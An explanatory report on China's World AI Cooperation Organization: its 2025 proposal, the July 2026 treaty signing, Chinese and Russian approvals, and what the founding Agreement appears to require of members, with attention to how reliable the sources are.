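# The World AI Cooperation Organization: China's Intergovernmental Body for Artificial Intelligence

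## What is the World AI Cooperation Organization, and does it exist yet?

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an intergovernmental body for artificial intelligence that China proposed and will host in Shanghai. Its founding treaty is the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization ("the Agreement"). On 6 November 2026, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, which legislates between the yearly sessions of China's parliament, voted to ratify the Agreement, according to the state news agency Xinhua (*China passes law against cross-border corruption*, 2026).

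Three days later, a reporter asked foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun about the vote. Guo called China the organization's "initiator and host country" and the first to ratify. He said it had 38 founding members and promised it would focus on practical cooperation and capacity building for Global South countries. Xinhua's Chinese-language site, 新华网, reported his answer in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织* (2026).

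Months before this news, on 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the Agreement, and Xi Jinping announced the organization's establishment at a conference in Shanghai the next day. But in the same November answer, Guo described WAICO as still being set up. Guo said that ratification showed China's commitment to that process (*choujian*, a word for preparing and building something that does not yet exist), and that China would keep pushing the organization towards actual operation. So WAICO exists as a signed treaty with a host country and a list of signatories, but there is no good evidence so far that it exists as a working organization.

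### What the November vote did

The ratification decision is one sentence long. It approves the Agreement that China's representative signed in Shanghai on 16 July, according to the full text that 北京日报 reproduced from Xinhua in *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). It contains no reservations, no copy of the treaty and no terms for entry into force. 新华网's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026) reports that the 154 Standing Committee members present also passed laws on Antarctic activities, water, cross-border corruption and public-interest litigation that morning, amended fifteen other laws and removed the minister of industry and information technology.

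This was a step under Chinese law, but a state normally becomes bound by a multilateral treaty when it deposits an instrument of ratification, a formal document, with the government or body that keeps the treaty's records. Neither of Xinhua's accounts of the session mentions such a deposit. The six presidential orders that Xi signed that day concern the new laws and the minister's removal. Governments often deposit these instruments without publicity, so China may well have done so since, but the public record shows only domestic approval.

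### How a treaty body comes to exist

States usually create an organization of this kind in five steps, and most of the confusion about WAICO comes from mistaking the first step for the last.

Governments first sign a treaty, which settles its text and signals that they intend to join. If the treaty requires ratification, signing alone does not oblige a state to carry it out. But under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, a state that has signed subject to ratification must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

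Ratification is a state's formal consent to be bound by the treaty, usually given after its parliament or cabinet has approved it. The treaty enters into force once its own condition is met, most often a set number of ratifications. If it has no such condition, the Vienna Convention's default is that every negotiating state must consent first. From then on the treaty binds the states that have ratified it, and the organization ordinarily acquires the legal standing to sign contracts, hire people and hold property. The members then hold a first meeting, where they typically adopt rules of procedure, choose a head and approve a budget. After that, the organization hires staff, receives funding and begins its work.

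The World Health Organization was set up the same way, at an ordinary pace. Governments signed its constitution in July 1946, it entered into force in April 1948, and the first assembly met that June. By that measure, it is not unusual for WAICO to be unfinished less than five months after signature.

| Step | WAICO's position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Signature | Done by 29 countries on 16 July 2026; China's count of founding members had reached 38 by 3 November |
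| Ratification | China's legislature approved the Agreement on 6 November; no known report of a second ratification |
| Entry into force | No known report |
| First meeting of the members | No known report; China convened the signatories on 17 July, before any ratification |
| Staff, budget and regular work | Chinese officials in November still described operation as something they were working towards |

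The absence of known reports doesn't prove that no other country has ratified the treaty. A government in Central Asia or Africa could approve it by decree and publish the decree in its own language without attracting foreign coverage. But China has an obvious interest in publicizing a second ratification. 经济日报's *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary republished on 15 November from another state newspaper, *Guangming Daily*, credits China with creating the conditions for the organization to operate and with setting an example for the other founding members. That would be an odd thing to write if several of them had already ratified.

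新浪网's *世界人工智能合作组织(WAICO)推进会成功召开* (2026), an item on the Chinese web portal Sina, describes a "promotion meeting" held in Shanghai on 17 July, the day after the signing, by China's foreign ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the country's economic planning agency. Representatives of the signatories exchanged views on global AI governance, industrial cooperation, and how to build and run WAICO. This was a discussion among governments about an organization they meant to build, rather than a first meeting of WAICO itself, and the item records no decision taken in WAICO's name.

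The NDRC gave the clearest official account of WAICO's progress. At a press conference on 3 November, Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of its department for innovation and high technology, said that China was "currently" working to put WAICO into operation and that 38 countries had joined as founding members. The business outlet Yicai (第一财经) reported the remarks in *我国正推动世界人工智能合作组织实体化运行进程* (2026). Wang and Guo both used the Chinese phrase *shitihua yunxing*, which means roughly "operating as an actual entity". Officials would have little reason to use it for a body that already had a working office.

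The five steps do not always happen in order. The treaty banning nuclear test explosions opened for signature in 1996 and has still not entered into force, yet its preparatory commission in Vienna has employed staff and run monitoring stations for decades. WAICO could likewise start training courses or open a secretariat under an interim arrangement, with China paying, long before enough countries had ratified. It would then be operating before it was a complete legal person. The Agreement could also enter into force and leave a body with members, a seat and very little to do. The number of ratifications is therefore only a partial guide to whether WAICO exists.

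### Who counts as a member

An intergovernmental organization, such as the United Nations, is a body that states create by treaty and join as members. A company, university or charity can advise such a body or work with it, but cannot join as a state does. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO, on the basis of the Agreement, as an "independent intergovernmental international organization". "Independent" here means at least that WAICO has its own treaty. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, places it outside the UN system.

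Xinhua calls WAICO the world's first intergovernmental organization for AI. This is plausible if it means the first body founded by its own treaty and devoted entirely to AI. The Global Partnership on AI, which a group of governments launched in 2020, has no such treaty. But Xinhua's claim will be fully true only once WAICO's treaty is in force.

"Founding member" is the term most likely to mislead, because the foreign ministry uses it for countries that have signed, whether or not they have ratified. The number therefore grew without any ratification. It stood at 29 on 16 July, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that representatives of five more countries signed on 31 July. Wang gave the figure of 38 three days before China's own legislature voted. The 38 are governments that have signed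 the text, and only one of them is known to have completed approval at home.

### Three terms in China's promises

Guo and Wang both described what WAICO is for in a vocabulary that recurs in nearly every Chinese statement about it.

The Global South is a loose political term for developing countries, mostly in Africa, Asia and Latin America. It has no agreed list of members and has little to do with the equator. Chinese officials generally include China, though some dispute this because it has the world's second-largest economy. Guo's promise of cooperation "for the Global South" therefore leaves unclear which countries would qualify for help.

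Capacity building means help that lets a country use or develop AI itself, such as a training course for officials, time on a computing cluster, a dataset in a local language, or a model that local engineers can adapt. The term covers anything from a two-week seminar to a data center, so projects described this way can differ greatly in scale, cost, and lasting effect.

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters (the numbers that training produces, also called weights) anyone can download, run and modify. A ministry or university with suitable computers can run such a model itself, without sending data abroad or relying on a foreign company for continued access. Strictly, "open source" also requires the code and enough information about the training data to rebuild the model, but officials and journalists often use the two terms interchangeably. Wang said, without mentioning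 weights, that China would promote "open source" AI for wide benefit and encourage countries to build systems suited to their own culture and development needs. In practice, this would most likely mean open-weight models.

### WAICO and the Shanghai conference

WAICO is easy to confuse with the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), a yearly event in Shanghai with speeches, panels and exhibitors. Attending WAIC doesn't require ratifying an agreement. China combined the 2026 conference with a "High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance", and it opened on 17 July, the day after governments signed the Agreement in the same city.

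Premier Li Qiang presented the proposal for WAICO at WAIC in 2025, and Xi announced its establishment there in 2026. But taking part in the conference does not make an agency, company or scientist a member or partner of WAICO. This applies to the UN Environment Programme, whose chief digital officer, Golestan Radwan, was a guest at the 2026 conference. According to a transcript on a Fudan University site, she said there that more cooperation on AI is "definitely needed" and that her agency is ready to help.

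### How far to trust the sources

Nearly everything public about WAICO starts with the Chinese government. That is less of a handicap for some questions than for others.

The foreign ministry, the NDRC and Xinhua are good sources for dates, votes, signatures and the wording of official positions. They were present, and other governments would notice if Beijing falsely named them as signatories. They are also believable when they report less progress than China might like to show, as in the November remarks that the organization was still on its way to operating. Those remarks are the main reason to think that WAICO was not yet at work. The count of 38 is a little less certain than the count of 29 because neither Guo nor Wang listed the countries, so readers have to gather the later signatures from separate announcements.

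The same sources are much less trustworthy on what other people think. Xinhua's report of 17 July, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), describes WAICO as "widely considered" a step towards fair governance, without saying by whom. It also quotes UN Secretary-General António Guterres and Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, approvingly. The quotations may be accurate, but Xinhua, the host country's news agency, chose them and could have left out any reservations the speakers expressed. Commentaries such as the one from *Guangming Daily* are useful mainly as a guide to the official line.

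Outside reporting provides some check, but less than the number of articles suggests. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) appeared the day after Guo's briefing and adds nothing to what he said, so it can't count as a second confirmation. Headlines also tend to present the organization as further along than it was. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance* describes it as launched when it was still a proposal, a year before anyone signed. In July 2026 Caixin Global wrote that China had "formally launched" it. Stan's report for the technology site The Next Web, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), announces a founding in its headline, but the summary beneath more accurately describes a treaty "to establish" the body. On the day of the signing, Xinhua's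 *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) was careful to say that WAICO "will be" an intergovernmental organization, but a Xinhua headline the next day described mankind as creating one.

Analysts try to infer China's motives and WAICO's likely effects from the speeches, the membership and earlier Chinese initiatives. Some of these inferences are well argued, but no one has reported WAICO making a decision of its own. They need to be kept separate from what governments have signed, what China has promised and what anyone has done.

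## How did China's proposal become a signed agreement?

China first backed the idea of an international institution for AI in October 2023, when it wanted governments to discuss the institution within the United Nations. In July 2025 it proposed a separate organization instead, and 29 countries signed the treaty 355 days later. Good public records exist for most of this history, but not for the writing of the Agreement, which is the part that matters most to WAICO's members.

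### Starting at the United Nations, 2023–2024

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, at a summit for countries in the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure program. The full text, published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), is a nonbinding statement of principles. It calls for people-centered AI, testing based on risk level, human control of AI systems, and an equal right for every country to develop and use the technology. It also opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". This was clearly aimed at the United States, which had tightened its limits on selling advanced chips to China the day before.

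In the Initiative's last sentence, the most important for what came later, China supported discussions "within the United Nations framework" on establishing an institution to govern AI. Nothing in the Initiative suggests a separate body in Shanghai. The United Nations' *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) shows that China's ambassador sent the text to the UN Secretary-General five days after Xi's speech.

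China's next step was also at the UN, where the General Assembly adopted its resolution *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) on 1 July 2024. The resolution, as given in Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on enhancing international cooperation on AI*, covers technology transfer "on mutually agreed terms" and help for developing countries in line with their own priorities. Such resolutions are recommendations, and this one created no new organization.

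More than 140 countries sponsored the resolution, though, and the United States supported it, according to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, thanked Washington for its "positive role" and then criticized a proposed US Treasury rule that would restrict American investment in Chinese AI. The Assembly adopted the text by consensus, without a vote, so the "over 140 countries saying yes" in Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024) were its sponsors. They made up nearly three-quarters of the UN's members. China now knew that most governments would sponsor a Chinese text on AI, at least when it dealt with help for developing countries and required nothing of its sponsors.

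WAIC began in 2018 as an industry event, but by 2024 it had become a place where ministers met. In the same week as the UN resolution, the conference issued the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024), a general text on developing AI while keeping it safe, controllable and fair. According to Sixth Tone's *China-Proposed Global AI Organization Launched at WAIC*, China also held its High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance alongside the conference for the first time that year.

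In September 2024, China and Zambia hosted a meeting on AI capacity building at the UN in New York, where Foreign Minister Wang Yi presented China's AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The plan offered developing countries cooperation on infrastructure, training and data. That December, China and Zambia convened the first meeting of the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. A UN "group of friends" is an informal caucus with no treaty and no power to bind anyone. *China's Pivot on Global AI* (Basu, 2026), an essay for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, puts the Group's membership at eighty countries and UN entities. Basu also writes that the Group tabled the July 2024 resolution, which can't be right if it first met five months later.

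The Group gave China a regular audience for its ideas on AI. Caixin Global reports that the plan for WAICO sped up after China and Zambia promoted capacity building at UN headquarters, but it doesn't give a date or explain the connection.

### The proposal of July 2025

Premier Li Qiang proposed the organization on 26 July 2025, when he opened that year's WAIC. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) attributes the details to unnamed "sources involved in the matter". They said the organization would promote practical cooperation on innovation, help the Global South build capacity, and align countries' development strategies, rules and technical standards more closely. Shanghai was the tentative choice for the headquarters, and China was ready to discuss arrangements with any country willing to join. China published no draft charter, but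 Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said the body would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business.

The same day, the conference released a thirteen-point plan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan doesn't mention the proposed organization, but much of its content appears in three later descriptions of WAICO: the foreign ministry's summary of the Agreement; the Chair's Statement from the 2026 conference, which BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026) reproduces; and *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a notice from the RCC, which brings together the communications authorities of post-Soviet states.

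| Point in the 2025 plan | Place in WAICO's stated purposes |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Broad participation in developing and spreading AI | General aim of international cooperation |
| 2. Open innovation and fewer technology barriers | Capacity in "innovation" |
| 3. AI in industry, health care, farming and other fields | Capacity in "application" |
| 4. Data centers, networks and clean power, with help for the Global South | Wider access to AI technologies and services |
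| 5. Open-source communities and platforms | Support for open source, in RCC's list of functions |
| 6. High-quality data and lawful data sharing | None |
| 7. Energy and environmental costs | None |
| 8. Common standards, with a role for existing standards bodies | Harmonized standards, in RCC's list |
| 9. Governments as early users of reliable AI | None |
| 10. Risk assessment, testing and emergency response | A general aim of "safe" AI |
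| 11. The UN as "main channel" for digital governance | Respect for the UN Charter |
| 12. Capacity building | Central aim |
| 13. Dialogue among companies, researchers and governments | None |

Point 12 of China's plan most closely matches the Chair's Statement. In it, China wanted to strengthen developing countries' capacity in "AI innovation, application, and governance", and the statement gives WAICO almost the same task and wording. The most telling omission is point 13, on multistakeholder governance, in which companies, researchers and civil society also take part in making rules. The principles listed for WAICO include multilateralism, which is cooperation among governments. The commitment in point 11 also became much weaker, changing from working mainly through the UN to respecting the UN Charter.

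### A year of preparation with few records

Xi raised the proposal himself on 1 November 2025, in one sentence of a speech in Gyeongju, South Korea, at a summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies. He said WAICO would "provide the international community with public goods on AI", according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Continues to Attend the 32nd APEC Economic Leaders’ Meeting* (2025). Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) calls this the first time China's top leader had put the idea to a multilateral summit. By then, President Trump had already left South Korea, after meeting Xi two days earlier.

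On 17 June 2026, 29 days before the signing, China's State Council Information Office released *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper on global governance in general. At the launch, Wang Yi said that China was accelerating preparations for WAICO and welcomed all parties to join (Zhao, *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body*, 2026). That day, the state broadcaster CGTN (2026) described the organization in nearly the same words Xinhua had used eleven months earlier, and still treated Shanghai as a tentative choice.

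Governments must have exchanged drafts during that year, since 29 of them are unlikely to have signed a treaty they had not read. But no known report in English, Chinese or Russian describes a negotiating session. Fudan's account of the preparations mentions only continuing work between the 2025 conference, the APEC speech and the coming 2026 conference. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* reports that no government had formally announced before the signing that it would join. By contrast, Xinhua reported four rounds of consultations among member states for the 2024 UN resolution, which had far less at stake.

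No government has said who drafted the Agreement, but its wording offers some clues. Xi said at APEC that AI should develop in a "sound and orderly" way and be "beneficial, safe and fair". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarizes the Agreement's purpose as "healthy, orderly development" in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The summary also includes "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", a stock phrase of Chinese diplomacy that appears in the 2023 Initiative too.

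China very probably wrote the first draft, and its account of the organization's purpose survived any later negotiations. How much other states changed the rest is unknown. They may have won concessions on voting, money or the right to leave that were never made public, since governments often settle such matters privately through their embassies. At least one structural question seems to have remained open after the signing. According to Caixin Global, Kazakhstan's President Tokayev proposed the next day that his country host a regional office for Central Asia.

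### The signing and the announcement

Wang Yi signed for China on 16 July 2026. The foreign ministry named five of the other signatories:

- Zhaslan Madiyev, Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister and minister for AI
- Thongsavanh Phomvihane, deputy prime minister and foreign minister of Laos
- Mohammad Ishaq Dar, deputy prime minister and foreign minister of Pakistan
- Maxim Oreshkin, deputy chief of staff in Russia's presidential office
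- Airlangga Hartarto, Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs

BRICS Africa Channel reports that science minister Blade Nzimande signed for South Africa. None of these six signatories was a head of state or government. Their rank doesn't change the legal effect of their signatures, but the mix of posts suggests that some governments saw WAICO as a matter for diplomats and others as one for their technology or economic ministries. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. That makes 28, so China is presumably the twenty-ninth.

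Guterres watched the ceremony with representatives of other countries and international organizations. Many more delegations were in Shanghai for the conference that opened the next morning. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) counts official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations. Most of them had not signed the agreement, although some came from organizations that could not sign.

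Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time on 17 July. He told an audience that included Tokayev and the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand that WAICO had "come into being" and that "our vision from one year ago is now a reality". He also promised training and other help for developing countries. The Chair's Statement issued that day was more cautious, saying that WAICO "will be" the first intergovernmental organization on AI. A chair's statement normally needs only the host's approval, so it doesn't show that the other delegations agreed with its contents.

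In 2023 China wanted the UN to discuss a new institution, but by 2025 it was building one itself. Xi and Guterres both presented a smoother progression. In the speech, Xi listed WAICO among China's contributions since 2023, along with the Initiative, the UN resolution, the capacity-building plan, and a program called the AI Plus International Cooperation Initiative. Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, according to Xinhua.

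### Why China moved when it did

Basu's explanation is that the United States left a gap. Basu cites Vice President JD Vance's February 2025 speech in Paris, in which he treated safety concerns as a hindrance. The essay also points to cuts in the State Department's cyber diplomacy and American withdrawals from two international groups on digital policy in early 2026. In Basu's account, Beijing saw a chance to win developing countries over to its view that states should control technology.

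The dates support part of this. The 2023 Initiative and the 2024 resolution both came before Trump returned to office, and Washington supported the resolution, so an American retreat can't explain why China first took up AI governance. It better explains the change of approach in 2025. Even then, the withdrawals of 2026 came months after Li's proposal and could at most have helped China recruit members. Basu also wrote in May 2026 that developing countries had not backed China's new institutions, but 28 other governments signed the Agreement two months later.

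The dispute over chips is a more plausible influence on the proposal than the AI plan the White House had just published. ANSI's *China Announces Action Plan for Global AI Governance* (2025) notes that the White House plan came out only a few days before the proposal. That was too little time to devise an international organization and clear it through the Chinese government. The chip dispute, however, had lasted for years. China objected to American restrictions in 2023 and again at the UN in 2024, and in 2025 Li warned of an AI "monopoly".

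China's own technical progress fits the dates better. In *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, an article for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, Thome (2026) connects the country's growing confidence with models such as DeepSeek's R1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, six months before Li's proposal. Because R1 was open-weight, it gave China a strong product to offer other countries. Thome also mentions Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but that model came out on the day of the signing, too late to have influenced the plan.

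The UN's own plans may also have mattered. By mid-2025 its members were preparing a scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI. China supported both in its Action Plan, but neither was the governing institution it had raised in 2023. If Beijing still wanted a permanent organization with a headquarters, it would have to build one outside the UN. This explanation is an inference, and Chinese officials say instead that WAICO answers the call of the Global South. Support for the 2024 resolution shows demand for help with AI, but not that developing countries wanted a new organization to provide it. The official accounts name no government that had asked for one.

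Li made the proposal at one WAIC, and governments signed the agreement on the eve of the next, in time for Xi to announce the result. Wang Tianchan, a researcher at the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies, told Sixth Tone that Xi's attendance showed how closely the event matched national priorities. With the date fixed and Xi on the program, officials would have been under pressure to have a text ready, even if they had to leave some practical arrangements for later.

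## What does the founding agreement commit members to?

As far as outsiders can tell, the Agreement commits members to very little about AI itself. It sets up an organization for cooperation, and no official description mentions rules that members' companies, laboratories or ministries must follow when they build or use AI. Members may still take on the ordinary duties of belonging to an international body, such as paying a contribution or giving its staff legal immunity, but the official summaries leave out the clauses that would set those duties.

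### The missing text

None of the official announcements reproduces the treaty. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs summarized it in three sentences on the day of the signing. China's legislators had more information before they ratified it. On 4 November, two days before the vote, Lou Qinjian, chair of the National People's Congress's foreign affairs committee, briefed the Standing Committee's leaders on his committee's review of the treaty. Xinhua reported the briefing but not what Lou said.

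The text will probably be published eventually. China's 1990 law on concluding treaties requires the Standing Committee to publish the treaties it ratifies in its gazette, and the UN Charter requires UN members to register their treaties with the UN, which publishes them. A treaty can be registered only after it enters into force, so the gazette is the more likely source for now.

The text may also be available in Russian. Russia's government accepted the Agreement by a decree published on the country's official legal portal on 18 November, and such decrees sometimes include the treaty as an annex. But neither *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* (Kazakov, 2026), a report for the Russian broadcaster Vesti, nor *俄罗斯政府已批准关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes any of the treaty's articles. Acceptance has the same legal effect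 as ratification, so China is no longer the only founding member to have approved the Agreement domestically.

### What the summaries cover

The fullest official account is a Xinhua report of 19 July 2026. It lists the subjects in the Agreement as purpose, basic principles, functions, organizational structure, decision-making procedure and membership, and ends the list with *deng*, Chinese for "and so on". The list doesn't name finances, withdrawal, disputes or entry into force, but founding treaties nearly always deal with these, so the Agreement probably does too.

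| Subject | What official sources say | What they leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose | To promote cooperation and global governance on AI, in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction" | Little of importance |
| Principles | The UN Charter, joint consultation, a people-centered approach, sovereign equality | Whether a member could hold another to any of them |
| Functions | Harmonized standards, interoperability and open source, according to RCC | The wording, and whether standards would be recommendations |
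| Organs | A headquarters in Shanghai | What the organs are, what they can do and who picks the head |
| Voting | The Agreement has a decision-making procedure | Consensus or majority, and whether decisions bind members |
| Membership | States that signed early are founding members | Terms for latecomers, and any special rights for founders |
| Money | Nothing | Fixed dues or voluntary gifts, and China's share |
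| Privileges and immunities | Nothing | Whether members other than the host must grant any |
| Withdrawal and disputes | Nothing | Notice periods, and who settles a disagreement |
| Entry into force | Nothing | How many ratifications the treaty needs, and any waiting period |

The last row matters most in the short run. The World Health Organization's constitution needed 26 UN members to become parties before it took effect, while the treaty of the India-based International Solar Alliance needed 15 states. If WAICO's threshold is below ten, a few more governments could bring the Agreement into force within months, and the other signatories would not yet legally be members. If the threshold is closer to thirty, the wait could last years.

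The Agreement stayed open for signature after the ceremony, and five signatures followed on 31 July. In November, Guo Jiakun was still inviting more countries to join, according to Yicai, but he didn't say whether they would sign as founders or accede later under different terms.

Kazakhstan has offered to hold WAICO's inaugural meeting in Astana, according to *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions*, an article in *The Astana Times* (Omirgazy, 2026), so the treaty probably doesn't require members to hold that meeting in Shanghai.

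### Different accounts of its functions

The official summaries of WAICO differ slightly. The RCC, a group of post-Soviet communications authorities, lists three aims: wider cooperation under the UN Charter, better access to AI technologies and services, and "safe, ethical, and trustworthy" AI. Sputnik listed the same aims in nearly the same words four months later, so both probably drew on one Russian summary and count as one source. The phrase about access also appears in Xinhua's account of 19 July, so it may well come from the treaty itself. "Ethical" appears in the Russian and Kazakh descriptions but not in the foreign ministry's.

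The larger difference concerns technical standards. RCC names three main functions for WAICO:

- harmonizing technical standards, which means getting countries to use the same specifications, for instance for testing a model or labeling a dataset
- ensuring interoperability, so that systems from different suppliers can work together
- supporting an open-source ecosystem

Of these, Xinhua's July account mentions only open source. Yet standards were central to the idea in November 2025, when Xi said in his APEC speech that WAICO would work through cooperation on "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", according to Xinhua's full text. By July 2026, the Chinese account referred to dialogue, "policy consensus" and sharing best practices.

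The treaty may well still include standards even though the publicity no longer mentions them. Six of RCC's members signed the agreement, so RCC was in a position to know. Chinese officials may also have played the subject down because a promise to write common rules could put off governments that wanted only training and equipment. Either way, giving WAICO the function of "harmonizing" standards doesn't by itself oblige Indonesia or Brazil to adopt the ones it produces. Most international standards are voluntary until a government writes them into law or a buyer puts them into a contract.

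### Three areas of work

Xinhua also set out three areas that WAICO would work on once it was running, and attributed the plan to unnamed "relevant parties", presumably Chinese officials. It didn't say that these areas come from the Agreement, and members could presumably change them.

Capacity building comes first, and it is the only area Xinhua calls a priority. The means are policy exchanges, technical cooperation, staff training and joint research, and the stated goal is for developing countries to benefit equally from AI. Xinhua doesn't say how much help a member would get or who would pay for it, so joining doesn't appear to entitle a government to training or computing resources.

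The next area is matching supply with demand. WAICO would act as a broker between countries that have models, chips, engineers or money and countries that have a problem they want AI to solve, or data and electricity to offer. For example, a health ministry that wanted software for reading chest X-rays in its own language could describe its needs and meet a developer and a funder through the organization. Xinhua ties this work to "AI+", China's policy of putting AI into existing industries and public services, with each country adapting it to its own conditions. The work also includes industrial cooperation and jointly built open-source projects. The resulting deals would be separate contracts between the parties, and may commit a government to far more than the Agreement does.

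The remaining area is support for global governance centered on the UN. WAICO would defend the UN Charter and help carry out the Sustainable Development Goals (the UN's development targets for 2030) and the Global Digital Compact, a text on digital cooperation that UN members adopted in 2024. Neither the goals nor the Compact is legally binding, and a WAICO member that promised to support them would almost certainly be repeating a political commitment it had already made at the UN.

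Training and brokering need staff and money more than legal powers. None of the three areas would require WAICO to inspect a data center or stop a company from releasing a model, which limits what it could do about dangerous systems.

### "Unnecessary" restrictions

The same Xinhua report says that joining WAICO does not affect a country's cooperation with third parties and will not bring "unnecessary constraints and restrictions" on its AI development. Xinhua places this assurance just after its list of the treaty's contents but doesn't attribute it to any article. If it is only an official's explanation, a member would have a hard time enforcing it.

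The assurance about third parties is believable as a description of China's position. A ban on working with American firms would have kept out many of the countries China wanted, and the official summaries contain no hint of one. Kazakhstan is a test case because it belongs to both WAICO and Pax Silica, a US-led group that works on supply chains for chips and critical minerals. It joined Pax Silica on 25 June, three weeks before it signed the Agreement, and China raised no public objection. Alekeyev (2026), in *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda*, an opinion piece in *The Astana Times*, notes that Kazakhstan built its national language model with the Chinese company 01.AI and gave teachers generative AI through OpenAI licenses.

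The assurance covers what WAICO will demand, but China can't promise how Washington will react. Alekeyev cites an August Reuters report on a draft State Department letter to 35 partner countries, which warned that membership of Pax Silica might be incompatible with rival frameworks. The department had not sent the letter, and its wording could still change. If it did send a similar letter, joining WAICO could affect a country's cooperation with third parties, even though the Agreement doesn't limit that cooperation.

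Read strictly, the promise about restrictions covers only "unnecessary" ones, and Xinhua doesn't explain who would decide which those are. World Trade Organization rules similarly forbid technical regulations that create "unnecessary obstacles" to trade, but governments can enforce that rule because the treaty sets out a test and lets them bring disputes to a panel. Nobody has described a comparable test or tribunal for WAICO.

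The simpler and likelier reading is that officials wanted to tell hesitant governments that WAICO would not regulate them, and used a stock qualifier. Xinhua introduces the assurance by calling WAICO a "platform" for exchange and cooperation, a word that suits a meeting place or a broker. But some members want more. Zhaslan Madiyev, the minister who signed for Kazakhstan, told Omirgazy's paper that countries now compete to shape international AI rules, and the article presents membership as a way to help write standards. WAICO's standards will matter only if somebody follows them, and members would then need to agree on what "unnecessary" means.

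### What kind of organization this implies

Judging by everything officials have said, WAICO is much closer to the International Solar Alliance than to the International Atomic Energy Agency in what it can require of its members. The Solar Alliance helps its members finance and install solar power, relies on voluntary contributions and sets no binding targets for solar capacity. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors to check that countries with safeguards agreements are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

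A treaty that founds an organization can give members duties toward it, such as paying dues, recognizing its legal status, protecting its staff and documents, and following its procedures. A treaty could also regulate AI itself, for example by requiring developers to test powerful models before release, banning certain uses or making governments report accidents. The foreign ministry's summary describes what the organization follows, upholds and aims to do, but not what member states must do. A "people-centered principle" in such a text guides the organization's work, and it would be very hard to show that a member had broken it.

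The best evidence on this point comes from Russia, where officials had the text of the Agreement. Russia's 1995 law on treaties requires certain agreements to go to parliament, including any that would hand state powers to an international organization, make its decisions legally binding on Russia or require changes to Russian statutes. According to Kazakov, Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin instead accepted the WAICO Agreement by government decree and told the foreign ministry to notify China. Russia's lawyers therefore seem to have concluded that the Agreement does none of those things.

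This is indirect evidence, and governments sometimes stretch such categories to save time. But it would have been odd for Russia to skip a parliamentary vote on a treaty that let WAICO give it binding orders. China did hold such a vote, but probably not because the agreement gives WAICO that power. Chinese law requires the Standing Committee to ratify a broad class of "important agreements", and a host country usually has to grant an organization tax exemptions and immunities that other members can grant more sparingly or not at all.

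Even if members' duties are weak at first, the voting clause could allow stronger ones later. The World Health Organization's assembly can adopt regulations on subjects such as the spread of disease, and these bind every member that doesn't reject them in time. A similar power in WAICO's treaty would let members make a technical standard binding without negotiating a new treaty. The Russian decree makes such a power unlikely, but only the treaty's text could confirm whether it exists.

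### Claims from 2025 about its design

Some descriptions of WAICO give it a far more elaborate structure. Several of the details appear in *China's WAICO proposal and the reordering of global AI governance*, an opinion piece by Xu that CGTN published after the July 2025 conference. Xu wrote that WAICO's governance model included voting rights for companies and a "tiered and phased membership pathway". Xu also described a rapid response unit and an "algorithmic compensation fund" that would collect a modest royalty on commercial AI revenues to help poorer countries.

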